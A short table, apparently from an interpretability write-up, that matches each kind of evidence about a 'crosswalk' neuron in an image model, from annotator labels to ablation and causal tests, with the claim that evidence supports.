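| Independent annotators gave similar labels to the top-activating images | "Annotators described its top images as crosswalks." |
| The label also has high recall and precision on images from the whole range of activation | "It responds mainly to pictures with crosswalks, and to most of them." |
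| Adding or removing a crosswalk changes the response, while similar stripes have little effect | "It responds to crosswalks themselves." |
| Ablating the neuron lowers accuracy on street scenes | "It contributes to recognising streets." |
| Removing the crosswalk lowers the "street" score, and much of that effect depends on the neuron's response to the crosswalk | "It contributes to the class 'street' by responding to crosswalks." |
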